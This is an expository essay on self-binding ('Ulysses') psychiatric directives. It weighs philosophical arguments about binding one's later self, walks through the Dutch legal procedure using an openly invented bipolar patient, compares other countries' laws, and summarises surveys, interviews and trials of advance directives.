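Davis, whom Standing and Lawlor cite, argued in 2008 that staff can justify enforcing a contract even if the patient is fully competent to refuse. He thinks they respect the patient's autonomy by doing so, and that this has nothing to do with deferring to the past. Part of being autonomous is shaping the circumstances one will live in. If P leaves hospital today, he gets what he wants today, but next month he may be living in an empty flat. By enforcing the contract, his doctors give him some control over how he will live then.

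Lundahl and colleagues call this kind of arrangement self-paternalism, but they don't think being self-imposed makes it harmless. A caregiver may have to restrain and medicate someone who is refusing, and is medically and legally responsible for doing so. They argue that only a clear benefit could justify this, and that for borderline personality disorder the benefit is doubtful. In earlier research in Stockholm, they found that some patients who came to emergency units would accept only compulsory admission, because they were afraid of acting on suicidal impulses. British clinical guidance warns that taking over responsibility in a crisis may weaken a patient's limited ability to cope. Lundahl and colleagues also cite research linking emergency visits and earlier admissions to a higher risk of later suicide. They acknowledge that this research did not look specifically at compulsory care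 for these patients, and that the effects of a very short detention are unknown. The patients who use crisis services most may also be the most unwell, so the link is weak evidence of harm. Still, a doctor who can't show that detention helps has little justification for overriding a competent refusal.

For P the benefit is easier to see, and he knows from past episodes what he is choosing between. Other people bind themselves without such experience. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on brain-computer interfaces, considers a research participant who agrees in advance to have her implant surgically removed but, after living with it, wants to keep it. *Consent in flux* argues that if she has capacity, the agreement should not automatically override a preference she formed through experience, and that her change of preference is not a sign of diminished autonomy. Standing and Lawlor reduce this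 problem by restricting contracts to people who have relapsed before, and to treatments those people have already tried and found effective.

A further difficulty for Davis's argument is that the later self is also trying to shape the future. This is easy to overlook with P and the smoker, because their mania and cravings pass and leave them with the consequences. But the older nobleman expects to go on being the person he now is, and he wants the estate for the rest of his life. The appeal to control over time seems to support his decision at least as much as it supports the decision of the young man who signed the document.

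### Plans and deeper concerns

Spellecy (2003), in *Reviving Ulysses contracts*, argues that enforcing a contract need not be strong paternalism, which overrides a person's competent choice for their own good. In his dissertation, *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), he had argued that Homer's arrangement protected Ulysses's plans for the future, but that modern contracts differ from it and need further justification. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. On Bratman's account, a person who has settled on a plan doesn't reopen it whenever a new desire comes along, a resistance to change that Spellecy calls "inertia". If people instead simply acted on their strongest desire, given what they believe, a patient's present desire to leave would be the most up-to-date guide to what he wants.

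A contract records a plan, so on Spellecy's view only rational reconsideration of the plan counts as a genuine change of mind. Standing and Lawlor explain that an assessor looks at how the person reached the decision, not whether it is a good one. The contract stands if the person has false beliefs, overlooks relevant reasons or wants things that clash with his fundamental plans. If the smoker says "just one", he has a desire but hasn't reconsidered anything, so his friend may refuse. But if he has just learned that he is dying, like the man in Schelling's example, the friend should probably hand over the packet.

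This test draws finer distinctions than a test of capacity. The inertia of plans gives the smoker a reason not to reopen the question every time he feels a craving, but it doesn't explain why someone else may stop him if he reconsiders badly. People abandon diets, degrees and engagements on impulse, and nobody may force them to continue merely because they reconsidered carelessly.

*Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (Van Willigenburg and Delaere, 2005) distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. Autonomy as sovereignty means being in control of one's own life, which makes it hard to see why anyone may overrule P. Autonomy as authenticity means being guided by the deep concerns that give a person an identity. Mania can cut P off from those concerns, and others would protect his authenticity by enforcing his contract, letting those concerns guide what happens to him until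 he recovers. Delaere (2010) developed a related account in a dissertation, which holds that people are autonomous if they identify wholeheartedly with parts of the story that makes them who they are. He concluded that this account could justify Ulysses contracts but not advance directives in Alzheimer's disease.

Lundahl and colleagues object that nobody can tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic with enough certainty to justify detaining someone. Defenders can't assume that the contract expresses the authentic desire, because that is what they have to prove. People's values change, and a patient whose new values never counted would be permanently bound by values they no longer held. Lundahl and colleagues also suspect that "the tail of consequence wags the dog of authenticity", meaning that people call a desire inauthentic because acting on it would be bad for the person.

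The suspicion is fair in some cases, but authenticity can also favour the harmful option. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may be acting on her deepest concern, and anyone who values authenticity would have to respect her refusal even if it killed her. The problem of knowing which concern is deepest is harder to answer. The young nobleman says that his ideals are essential to him, which is a very clear statement of an identity-conferring concern. Twenty years later he may be equally devoted to his family and his land, so his wife would have to decide which year she is asking about before she could say which concern is deepest.

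### Values that are still the person's own

Franklin-Hall argues that a person has authority to enter a Ulysses contract only insofar as her will when she signs expresses certain values better than her will does when others enforce the contract. Those values must still be attributable to her at the time of enforcement, so an enforcer can't appeal to a value merely because she once held it.

Franklin-Hall explains when a value remains attributable to someone in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024). The article is mainly about the interests of people with dementia, but he says that it uses the same idea as his work on Ulysses contracts. He starts from the ordinary case, in which a person's present values replace her former ones. He argues that values are judgments about what is worthwhile, and that people make up their minds over time, starting from what they thought before. An onlooker who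 weighs her old judgment against her new one is therefore ignoring the fact that she has revised it. Franklin-Hall doesn't rely on later judgments being better informed, because that would let bystanders overrule a competent person whenever they thought her judgment had got worse.

The exception depends on what Franklin-Hall calls answerability. A person is answerable for dropping a value if it makes sense to ask her why, which requires that she can still understand and appreciate her reasons for having held it. She need not have dropped it deliberately. Franklin-Hall's example is Don, who once wanted to stay a bachelor all his life but is now very happy with a wife and child. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can still see what appealed to him about a life without family responsibilities, so he has revised his values and the old ones no longer count. If an illness takes away a person's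 ability to understand a value, she hasn't revised it, and it remains hers.

The smoker is a fairly simple case on this account. If he still wants to give up, and would say so even while asking for a cigarette, his earlier request expresses his present values better than his begging. P could meet the condition in two ways. He may care about his home and savings as much as ever but wrongly believe that they are safe, in which case his contract serves those values better than his refusal. Or his mania may be so severe that he can no longer appreciate why he wanted protection. The nobleman fails the condition because he can readily explain why a young socialist would want to give away his land.

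Franklin-Hall's condition avoids some of Lundahl and colleagues' criticism because it doesn't need a theory of the true self, and the enforcer can often check it by asking. But it only limits the authority to make a contract. Someone with borderline personality disorder might meet the condition, since she may well still want to live while feeling an impulse to harm herself, yet meeting it would not make compulsory admission good for her.

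| Reason for holding to the earlier decision | Craving smoker | Person entering mania | Nobleman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later self lacks capacity | No, he has capacity | Only once capacity is lost, which may be too late | No |
| The later self is less competent, and a relapse is foreseeable | Possibly, if the craving is severe | Yes, for a limited time | No |
| Binding gives control over one's life across time | Yes, since the craving will pass | Yes, since he will live with the damage | Unclear, since the older man is also planning his future |
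| Binding protects a plan | Yes, unless he has rationally reconsidered | Yes, unless he has rationally reconsidered | Not if he has reconsidered; perhaps if his ideals merely faded |
| Binding protects authentic concerns | Yes, if giving up matters deeply to him | Yes, if mania has cut him off from them | Yes by the young man's account, no by the older man's |
| The earlier will better expresses values he still has | Yes, if he still wants to give up | Yes, if he misjudges the danger or can't appreciate his reasons | No |

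### A sincere change of values

The nobleman is the hardest case because his judgment is sound. The doctors who admit P and the friend who refuses the smoker can expect the mania or the craving to pass, and they may be thanked afterwards, but the nobleman's wife can't expect the young socialist to come back and thank her. He foresaw that he might sincerely change his mind, rather than merely lapse, and he asked her to treat that change as if it were a kind of death. In the version Parfit published in 1984, the young man even calls the man he may become his "corrupted later self", which assumes that any change would be for the worse.

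Parfit considers two ways in which the wife might conclude that her promise still binds her. She might take her husband's change of mind as proof that he can no longer make considered judgments. That would treat disagreement as a symptom, and Parfit supposes that she does not believe it. Or she might decide that the man now asking is not the man she made the promise to. Parfit thinks that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as memory, character and intention, and that this comes in degrees. If the connections are weak enough, she may see her middle-aged husband as only a later self of the man she married. Nobody could then release her from the promise, just as nobody can release someone who promised a friend, now dead, to look after his children.

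Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit's argument defeats its own purpose. Parfit also holds that a person's promise can bind only his present self. If the middle-aged landowner is somebody else, the young man had no right to give away the landowner's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife has had twenty years to change too, so she may not be the self who made the promise. Her marriage vows would be in doubt for the same reason. If her husband's younger self has in effect died, she is his widow, but only his wife can revoke the document. A man who loses his socialism also keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep at least some of his right to release her from her promise.

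Beck's objection creates a problem for the young man whether or not he and the landowner are the same person. If they are, the landowner is of sound mind and can release his wife from her promise. If they are not, the young man was disposing of someone else's property. Her promise may still have some moral weight, since she could feel disloyal to the man she married even if she thinks the landowner is the same person. But it is hard to describe the case so that the young man had both the right to bind the landowner and the right to stop him from undoing the commitment.

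In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, the law professor Bagchi gives a reason for not wanting him to have that power. People make commitments with limited knowledge and go on thinking afterwards, so they ought to revise some of what they decided. She calls this capacity "persistent agency", and argues that revising a commitment is valuable for the same reason as making one, because both let people shape their own lives. A change of mind may look sudden to others even when the reasons have been building up for years. The legal philosopher Dori Kimel suggests that people can protect themselves by attaching conditions to their promises. Bagchi replies that the earlier self decides whether to attach any, and someone with no doubts won't bother. The young nobleman's only doubt was whether he would stay faithful to his ideals, and he made no provision for discovering that they were mistaken.

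Bagchi's argument doesn't show that the later self should always win. Matsumura's *Binding Future Selves* (2014), a study of how American courts treat deeply personal agreements, finds no good reason to favour the later self by default. Contract law generally holds people to what they agreed even if they regret it. People understand their lives by looking forward as well as back, which he thinks counts in favour of enforcement. A person who could never commit a later self could not take on a long project with anyone else. Most contracts, however, have another party who is relying on them, whereas the nobleman's wife loses nothing of her own if he releases her.

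The peasants do lose something if he revokes the document, and the young man could have bound himself by promising the land to them. That would have been an ordinary promise to other people. They would have held the power to release him, and his change of heart would not have ended their claim. Instead he had his wife guard his ideals on his own behalf, so he kept the right of release. She can still ask why he has changed his mind and hold off signing until he tells her. If he can give her a considered answer, by Spellecy's test and by Franklin-Hall's she should let him revoke the document.

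## How a self-binding psychiatric directive works, from drafting to release

P lives in England, but his plan for early admission would have a statutory basis in the Netherlands, where the law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. Gergel and Owen trace the provision to patients' organizations that were unhappy with liberal reforms of 1994, which let doctors compel treatment only when danger was immediate. The organizations wanted patients to be able to secure compulsory treatment sooner. The current rules are in the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), the compulsory care act that replaced the older law in 2020.

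An invented patient, Marijke, illustrates the procedure. She is 44, has bipolar disorder and runs a flower shop in Haarlem. In each of her last two manic episodes she took out loans, ordered far too much stock and gave most of it away. By the time doctors could treat her against her will, she owed more than a year's income. She is now well and wants them to step in earlier next time.

### Writing the directive

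Anyone aged sixteen or over may make a self-binding directive if they have decision-making capacity, which the Act describes roughly as the ability to reasonably assess their own interests concerning their psychiatric care. Marijke writes hers with her care manager, the professional responsible for her treatment, and may bring a relative or an independent patients' adviser to help. An independent doctor, or another expert from a category the minister has designated, must certify whether she has capacity. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) point out in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* that ordinary Dutch advance directives need no such assessment, even though people can use them to refuse life-saving treatment.

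The Act also lists what the directive must contain.

| The Act requires | Marijke writes |
|---|---|
| The circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care | Less than four hours' sleep on three nights running, and either orders €2,000 above normal or giving away stock |
| The care she may receive, and its maximum duration | Admission, and the antipsychotic that worked last time, for up to six weeks |
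| The circumstances in which compulsory care ends | A week of sleeping six hours a night, and a sensible conversation about the shop's accounts |
| The directive's period of validity | Two years |
| Relatives or friends to contact | Her brother Joost |

Marijke, her care manager and the medical director sign and date the document. The medical director, the psychiatrist responsible for an institution's compulsory care procedures, sends copies to the care provider and the public prosecutor, among others. A care plan goes with the directive.

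The same rules apply if Marijke wants to change or revoke the directive. She would need a new statement about her capacity and the same three signatures, which stops her from revoking it in the middle of an episode. But she also has to go through this procedure with two professionals if she is well and no longer wants the arrangement, and the Act's chapter on these directives has no provision for a case in which one of them declines to sign. The ordinary rule that a competent patient can withdraw consent without giving a reason does not seem to hold here. She has some protection, since she can let the directive lapse at the end of its period of validity.

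### From the first signs to the judge

In April, Marijke starts sleeping three hours a night and orders a lorryload of tulips. Joost rings her care manager, who may not agree that she is relapsing. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed Dutch patients and professionals for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. One patient recalled that her sister had rung to report that she was unwell, but staff had seen her the day before and noticed nothing. Within weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Another patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to tell this from hypomania, the milder stage before full mania. Marijke has tried to avoid this problem by using numbers in her directive.

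Suppose the care manager agrees with Joost, and Marijke refuses to go to hospital. The directive alone doesn't authorize anyone to take her there. Someone must first obtain a court order, and under the 2020 Act this means going through the ordinary procedure for compulsory care:

1. The medical director or another professional applies to the public prosecutor, who begins preparing a petition and makes sure that the medical director has the directive. The court arranges a lawyer for Marijke if she has none.
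2. A psychiatrist who is independent of the care provider, and has not treated Marijke for at least a year, examines her. The psychiatrist reports on her symptoms, on whether they are leading to serious harm, and on the care she needs.
3. The care manager settles the care plan after consulting Marijke and her family, and the medical director checks it.
4. The prosecutor decides within four weeks whether the case meets the legal criteria and, if it does, petitions the judge immediately.
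5. The judge decides whether to authorize compulsory care.

According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025), the judge must find that Marijke has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm. The proposed care must be necessary, likely to work and proportionate to the harm it prevents, and compulsion must be a last resort.

Marijke can lawfully slow this process down by asking, within three days of hearing about the petition, for time to write her own plan for avoiding compulsory care. If the medical director agrees, the preparations stop for two weeks and the prosecutor's time limit becomes six weeks. The medical director may refuse if the risk of harm is too urgent for a delay or if an earlier plan of Marijke's has failed. This is a valuable protection for most patients, but Marijke wrote her directive because she knew she would be persuasive at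 this stage.

It is unclear how much the directive lowers the threshold for acting. The ethicist Matthé Scholten told Ruhr University Bochum (2023) that social and financial damage often comes before patients meet the usual criteria for compulsion, as it did for P. But the Dutch definition of serious harm includes a considerable risk of serious financial damage, so a judge does not have to wait until Marijke has lost her shop. A psychiatrist interviewed by van Melle and colleagues thought that a directive allowed him to act before his patient met even this criterion. The Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting*, an explanatory memorandum to a draft reform of the Act, is stricter. The government expects the care manager to check both that the listed circumstances have occurred and that the case meets all the usual criteria. On this view the directive works mainly as evidence. A judge who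 has never met Marijke would not see a lorryload of tulips as serious harm, but her directive explains what happened the last two times.

If the judge grants the order, the hospital can admit and medicate Marijke. She should be released when she meets the conditions she set, or after six weeks at the latest. But doctors who think she needs longer can apply for an ordinary order that does not rely on the directive, so her limit doesn't guarantee release. Once she is well, she and her care manager can revise the document. A patient in the study by van Melle and colleagues said that each episode had taught her more about what to put in her directive, including which drugs she could tolerate.

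### Where the procedure breaks

Mania can develop in a few days. Authorization based on a Dutch directive can take more than four weeks, according to a three-country comparison by Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. By then Marijke could have done everything she wanted to prevent. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose case everyone, including the court, considered urgent. He had expected an order within three days, but it did not come.

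Dutch law has a faster route for emergencies, in which the mayor authorizes temporary compulsory care, but Marijke wrote her directive to prevent an emergency. One psychiatrist said that if a patient deteriorates quickly enough, the directive is "a mere sham", because staff have to use the emergency measure anyway.

In 2025 the Dutch government consulted on a shorter procedure. The medical director would start it, the care plan would already exist, and the judge would rule within three working days of receiving the petition. Staff could give temporary compulsory care in the meantime. An independent psychiatrist would still examine the patient and would also have to confirm that the circumstances listed in the directive had occurred. Van Melle and colleagues go further, suggesting that the treating psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts should apply together, and that a judge should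 hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. That would probably be fast enough for Marijke. But her lawyer would have only a day to find out whether she is relapsing or has just had a busy week, so the quality of the directive would matter more.

The complexity also discourages people from writing directives. Some professionals told van Melle and colleagues that they saw little point in helping a patient with a document that might not work in time. Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) had already warned in *Choosing to limit choice* that too many detailed rules would make it harder to give patients more power. The rules protect Marijke from being locked up wrongly, but they are based on the assumption that delay is the safer mistake, which she has said is not true in her case.

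Even a legally valid directive may not reach the people who need it. Van Melle and colleagues describe a woman who had asked for medication as soon as she was admitted. Her outpatient team told the ward about her directive only after a week, and she went without the medication until then. Under the Act, several people receive copies, but the police might take Marijke to a hospital in another city where nobody has heard of her. Scholten and colleagues note that police, social services, community teams and hospitals may all be involved in an admission, and that some may not know what a self-binding directive is.

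Pressure during drafting is harder to detect. Joost may have lent Marijke money, and her doctors may find it convenient to have her advance agreement to a drug she dislikes. Some influence is unavoidable. A psychiatrist who warns her that the hospital can't provide what she asks for is giving honest advice but also shaping what she signs.

Experts disagree about who should guard against this. Gergel and Owen want the patient and clinician to write the directive together. They see problems in giving relatives a formal role, because relatives can also apply pressure, may lack clinical knowledge, and may find that a manic patient turns against them if they have the power to enforce the document. Scholten and colleagues suggest involving a relative or a neutral person such as a peer support worker. A psychologist in the Dutch interviews gave an example that favours their suggestion. One of her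 patients had an intellectual disability and the patient's partner did not, so she thought the partner and the professionals should check each other's influence. Marijke's capacity certificate does not rule out such pressure, because a person can understand a document and still sign it to please someone.

### Acting early without overriding a competent refusal

Like P, Marijke may still have capacity in the first days of an episode, when her directive would be most useful. She might tell the psychiatrist that Mother's Day is coming, a competitor has closed, and she ran out of tulips last year. All of this could be true, and florists do work long hours in spring.

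A capacity-insensitive directive would apply regardless of her explanation, because the listed signs alone would be enough. This makes early action possible, which some writers have regarded as the whole point of a Ulysses contract. Gergel and Owen thought the Dutch law of 2008 had this design, and they objected that people with capacity must be free to revoke or revise an earlier decision. Their example is a directive that authorized six weeks of compulsory treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed any two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, neglecting herself, and a "basic rejecting attitude". Ordinary behavior, such as giving a dinner party in December and buying presents for the guests, might therefore have met the condition.

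The 2020 Act is harder to classify. *The role of patient competence in the new Dutch statute* (Vellinga, Hein and colleagues, 2021) finds that the Act gives capacity a more central place. Under its general principles, staff are to respect a patient's wishes about compulsory care unless she lacks capacity, her life is in acute danger, or she poses a considerable risk of serious harm to someone else. Likewise, according to the government's memorandum, staff should in principle apply a directive against a patient's resistance once she is found to lack capacity. So if the judge believes Marijke's account of the tulips and is satisfied that she has capacity, her refusal should apparently prevail as long as only her own money is at risk. The Act's broad definition of serious harm includes her debts, but that doesn't protect her if she still has the capacity to choose to run them up.

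Gergel and Owen propose a capacity-sensitive directive designed to keep the advantage of acting early. The patient lists behaviour that has reliably marked the start of her episodes, and says how many of these signs should prompt her clinicians to offer the treatment she asked for. If she refuses it, they immediately assess her capacity, using the list and her history as evidence. They can compel treatment only if they find that she lacks capacity, and a tribunal or court then oversees the treatment in the usual way.

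The list is meant to correct a weakness in ordinary assessments, which look mainly at what a person says on the day. Someone in early mania may be fluent and consistent. Gergel and Owen report that incapacity in mania is closely associated with losing insight into being ill and losing the ability to appreciate one's own situation. Marijke may know that people with bipolar disorder overspend when manic, yet not connect this with her tulips. An assessor who has her directive can ask how this order differs from the ones that ruined her last time. If she can answer, she is probably just busy. If she waves the question away, she may not appreciate her own situation, which a general conversation about flowers would not have revealed.

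It is less certain that assessors could do this reliably in the first days. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 percent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity, and another in which assessors mostly agreed with one another. But people already on a ward are usually well into an episode. The assessment could also become a formality, with assessors treating the listed signs as proof of incapacity, which would make the directive capacity-insensitive in practice. If assessors avoid that mistake, some patients will be judged to have capacity, go home and do the damage they had hoped to prevent. Gergel and Owen's design allows this, since it gives a patient with capacity the last word.

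The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN disability convention, rejects capacity tests altogether. In its first general comment (2014), it argued that states apply these tests in a discriminatory way to disabled people, that the tests are based on the assumption that the inner workings of the mind can be measured, and that people who fail them lose the right to have the law recognize their decisions. It wants states to replace substitute decision-making with support that helps people decide for themselves. The committee favours planning ahead, but holds that the person should state in the directive when it takes effect, and that this should not depend on a capacity assessment.

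That last point seems to support Marijke's list of signs. But the committee also opposes treating people against their will. When Marijke refuses in April what she asked for in January, the staff have two conflicting statements of her will, and the committee has ruled out the usual way of choosing between them.

Scholten, Gieselmann, Gather and Vollmann made this reply in a 2019 paper on psychiatric advance directives under the convention. They argued that the committee's interpretation makes directives ineffective in the situations where patients could use them most. Under their proposal, Marijke would first get help to understand and weigh her decision. Staff would then assess whether she could make it competently, and follow her earlier instructions only if she still could not. Gergel and Owen add that failing a capacity test for one treatment decision need not take away a person's standing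 as a holder of legal rights, which they think never fluctuates. They think the law would respect that standing by letting Marijke ask others to control her when she can't control herself.

This is a good answer to the claim that capacity tests are wrong in principle. The committee's doubts about the tests' accuracy, especially early in an episode, are harder to dismiss. Whether the tests discriminate depends on the surrounding law, which in some countries treats psychiatric patients very differently from everyone else.

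### How other countries divide the power

German law protects refusals most strongly. According to Gloeckler and colleagues, a person can refuse psychiatric treatment in an advance directive, and doctors must comply even if she has been involuntarily committed and treatment would be in her clinical interest. They can hold someone who is dangerous to others, but they can't treat her against her directive. She can revoke the directive without any formalities. Marijke could not use German law for her own plan. Scholten and colleagues explain that any treatment against a person's present wishes has to meet the general statutory criteria, and she can't replace them with her own conditions.

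It makes sense for a refusal of treatment to be easy to revoke, because someone who revokes one is accepting treatment that doctors already want to give. If Marijke could revoke her request for treatment just as easily, it would have no force when she needed it. Dutch law therefore makes requests like hers difficult to revoke, and adds the assessments and court hearing to guard against the danger this creates.

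In Switzerland, an advance refusal normally binds doctors, but once a patient is involuntarily committed, clinicians need only take their psychiatric directive into account. The same patient's refusal of heart surgery, for example, remains binding. Gloeckler and colleagues point out that people can be committed even if they have capacity. The UN committee's charge of discrimination is strongest against rules like these. In Switzerland, Marijke could consent in advance to coercive measures, but her consent would only inform the clinicians' decision.

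Washington State has allowed a form of self-binding since 2003, and Gergel and Owen knew of no other North American state that did. When making the directive, a person can choose to give up the right to revoke it while incapacitated, consent in advance to inpatient treatment, and list her own signs of incapacity. If she later refuses admission, two professionals must agree that she lacks capacity before the hospital can admit her. The directive allows the hospital to keep her for at most fourteen days, after which it must release her unless she agrees to stay or meets the criteria for ordinary commitment. Gergel and Owen doubt that the statute suits mania, because Washington defines capacity in terms of cognitive understanding, which manic patients often keep.

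In England and Wales, P's directive could only request admission. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would have to agree that admission was necessary, according to Scholten and colleagues. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law that October, introduces advance choice documents, in which people with capacity record their decisions, wishes and feelings about future mental health care. Health bodies will have to tell people about the documents and help them write one, and clinicians will have to consider what they contain. These duties take effect when ministers bring them into force by regulation, as part of a programme that the government expected to last about ten years.

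The Act does not make such a document self-binding. P could use one to ask for early admission, but professionals would still apply the statutory grounds for detention. The Act also tightens those grounds. Professionals will have to find a risk of serious harm and consider how soon it would occur, which could make it harder to admit P as early as he wants.

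## What studies of psychiatric directives have found

P is not unusual in wanting his doctors to overrule him. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed its mailing list a questionnaire about planning ahead, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. In one question, they read that some people think a "self-binding statement" is a good idea, and that its author wants their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932, 719 (77 percent) thought this was definitely or probably a good idea.

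In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons survey respondents wrote for their views on self-binding directives. After they excluded unclear answers, 565 people remained, of whom 463 (82 percent) endorsed self-binding, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected it. Endorsement was higher in this group than in the whole survey, partly because ambivalent people seldom gave a reason.

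Of the 463 patients who endorsed self-binding, 411 wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as faster treatment or lower risk, although academic writers usually defend these directives as a way of preventing harm. A few patients wrote about control, including one who already gives staff permission to "section" them (detain them under the Mental Health Act) and added, "It gives back the power to me." Detention doesn't seem to have put people off the idea, since 165 of the 193 who had been detained endorsed it.

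Among the 65 who rejected self-binding, 26 held that their thinking when unwell was valid. One of them enjoys mania and gets important things done during it, and finds depression far more destructive. This person expected a psychiatrist to press for a plan covering both, but a directive limited to depression might suit them if a psychiatrist agreed to it. Others objected on principle that a person who is "mad" is still human and has a right to make bad decisions. Eight of the 65 accepted that illness distorts their thinking but still rejected self-binding.

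The survey can't establish how common these views are. Bipolar UK emailed 20,134 people, and only 5.6 percent completed this questionnaire or a parallel one for carers. People interested in advance planning were probably the most likely to reply, and most of those who gave reasons were white British, female and well educated. The 719 supporters were less than 4 percent of everyone the charity emailed. They show that some people with the illness want such a directive, but they could be a small minority of patients.

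Another problem is that the question never mentions force. Someone who had refused hospital treatment in their care plan could have answered yes, hoping staff would stick to the refusal. At least one person seems to have read it that way, and rejected self-binding because a dangerous patient might have written that they wanted to stay at home.

Gergel and colleagues also think the answers ease the worry that doctors would act too early. Most people described a clear shift into distorted thinking, and only twelve were concerned that a directive might take effect before they had lost capacity. But people writing a line or two about being "unwell" were probably remembering full episodes, not the first few days, when P wants his doctors to act. One ambivalent respondent had sometimes been "unwell but still perfectly able to make my own decisions" and at other times unable to make them.

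### Interviews in the Netherlands and Germany

In a Dutch study, van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had self-binding directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to imagine having such a directive, but these patients had legally recognized ones. One said that without the directive nobody could admit them in time, because they never became dangerous enough to meet the usual criteria. Another found following their own plan less stigmatizing than having an institution impose treatment for lack of insight, and "felt less small". The policy expert said that having a directive reassured some patients so much that they continued voluntary treatment and never needed the directive.

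A directive can also add to a patient's grievances. One man had written in his that during psychosis he wanted biperiden, a drug for the side effects of antipsychotics, instead of the antipsychotics themselves. Staff did not give it to him, presumably because it doesn't treat psychosis. He believed they were saving money, and said that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists. When he wrote the directive, someone should have told him that doctors would not follow it.

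Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, spoke to 22 patients, relatives, professionals and researchers in Germany, where the law does not explicitly provide for self-binding. Patients and relatives tended to see early admission as help, even when involuntary, but were warier of early forced medication. One professional described families in which arguments about how to live get mixed up with judgments about illness, and a relative might produce the directive mid-argument and say it was time to use it.

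Neither the patients nor the professionals raised the objections that most trouble philosophers and lawyers, such as that the patient cannot change their mind or that consent expires. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports a similar result from the three-country comparison by Scholten and colleagues. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that these objections may not apply in practice. That conclusion seems too quick because, as they acknowledge, they recruited patients who already had directives and professionals who had worked with directives. A patient who thought that signing would wrong their later self would not have signed. The patients were also presumably well when interviewed, so the interviews record the views of the self who does the binding.

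### Autonomy on both sides

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 academic articles and counted the reasons that appeared in them.

| Reason for self-binding | Articles | Reason against | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| It promotes autonomy | 38 | It diminishes autonomy | 26 |
| It improves wellbeing and reduces harm | 24 | It is too hard to put into practice | 21 |
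| It improves relationships | 15 | Capacity is hard to assess | 18 |
| It can justify coercion | 14 | It raises problems of personal identity | 18 |
| Patients and professionals support it | 6 | It is hard to legislate for | 17 |
| It reduces coercion | 5 | It may cause harm | 3 |

Autonomy appears in 38 articles on one side of the debate and 26 on the other, so at least 14 of the 50 articles must mention it on both sides. The reviewers counted a reason whether or not the article's author accepted it, so the totals measure how much attention each reason gets, not how many people believe it. Only seven of the articles included empirical evidence.

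Stephenson and colleagues explain the split by contrasting autonomy with negative liberty, much as van Willigenburg and Delaere contrasted authenticity with sovereignty. If a hospital keeps Marijke, the florist, from going back to her shop during a manic episode, it may protect her autonomy, in the sense of living by her considered judgments and long-term plans. But it reduces her negative liberty, her freedom to do what she wants at the time. So both sides can be right about how this affects her and still disagree about whether the hospital should do it.

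The reviewers suggest that anyone thinking of writing a directive should consider which kind of autonomy matters more to them. This is sensible advice for Marijke in January, but it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because it lets her earlier self decide whether its wishes should override her later ones. In April, when she wants to go home, she might rank the two kinds of autonomy the other way round.

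Some of the disagreement may also come from loose definitions. Many articles don't say whether they mean capacity-sensitive or capacity-insensitive directives. Mill's argument about slavery, for example, applies mainly to capacity-insensitive directives. An author who attacks those may not disagree with one who defends capacity-sensitive directives.

### Trials of directives meant to avoid coercion

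The most encouraging trial comes from France. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (2022) followed 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been compulsorily admitted in the previous year. The researchers invited half of them to write a directive with help from a peer worker, someone with experience of mental distress and training in supporting others. Over the next year, 27.0 percent of this group were compulsorily admitted, compared with 39.9 percent of the control group. The true difference could plausibly be between 4 and 22 percentage points.

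The two groups did not differ significantly in total admissions, so some people may have gone into hospital voluntarily instead of under compulsion. That would still be a gain for anyone who dreads being detained. People offered a peer worker also reported fewer symptoms and a greater sense of empowerment, but it is hard to know how much the document contributed, since they also had the peer worker's company and support.

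*Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger English trial of joint crisis plans, in which patients negotiate with their clinicians how staff should treat them in an emergency. Among 569 people with severe mental illness, 18 percent of those offered a plan were later sectioned, compared with 20 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Relationships with clinicians improved slightly. Thornicroft and colleagues found signs that some sites had not done the planning properly and had combined it with routine review meetings that took little account of what patients wanted.

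An earlier English trial, by Henderson and colleagues, succeeded with a similar plan. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference to clinicians' commitment. In Henderson's trial, a senior nurse whom most of the local teams knew led the planning, whereas the facilitators in the larger trial were more junior and the teams didn't know them. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact. It also suggests that directives may do little in ordinary services, where staff have less reason to be enthusiastic.

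Pooled results are more favourable. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses, in which Molyneaux and colleagues found 25 percent fewer compulsory admissions and de Jong and colleagues found 23 percent fewer. The second covered 13 trials and 2,970 patients, but according to NEJM's summary the trials tested four kinds of intervention, including compulsory outpatient treatment, so only some concerned advance statements. The 25 percent figure comes from five trials, none of which tested a legally enforceable plan. Without one trial that lost many of its participants, the estimate drops to 22 percent and falls just short of statistical significance.

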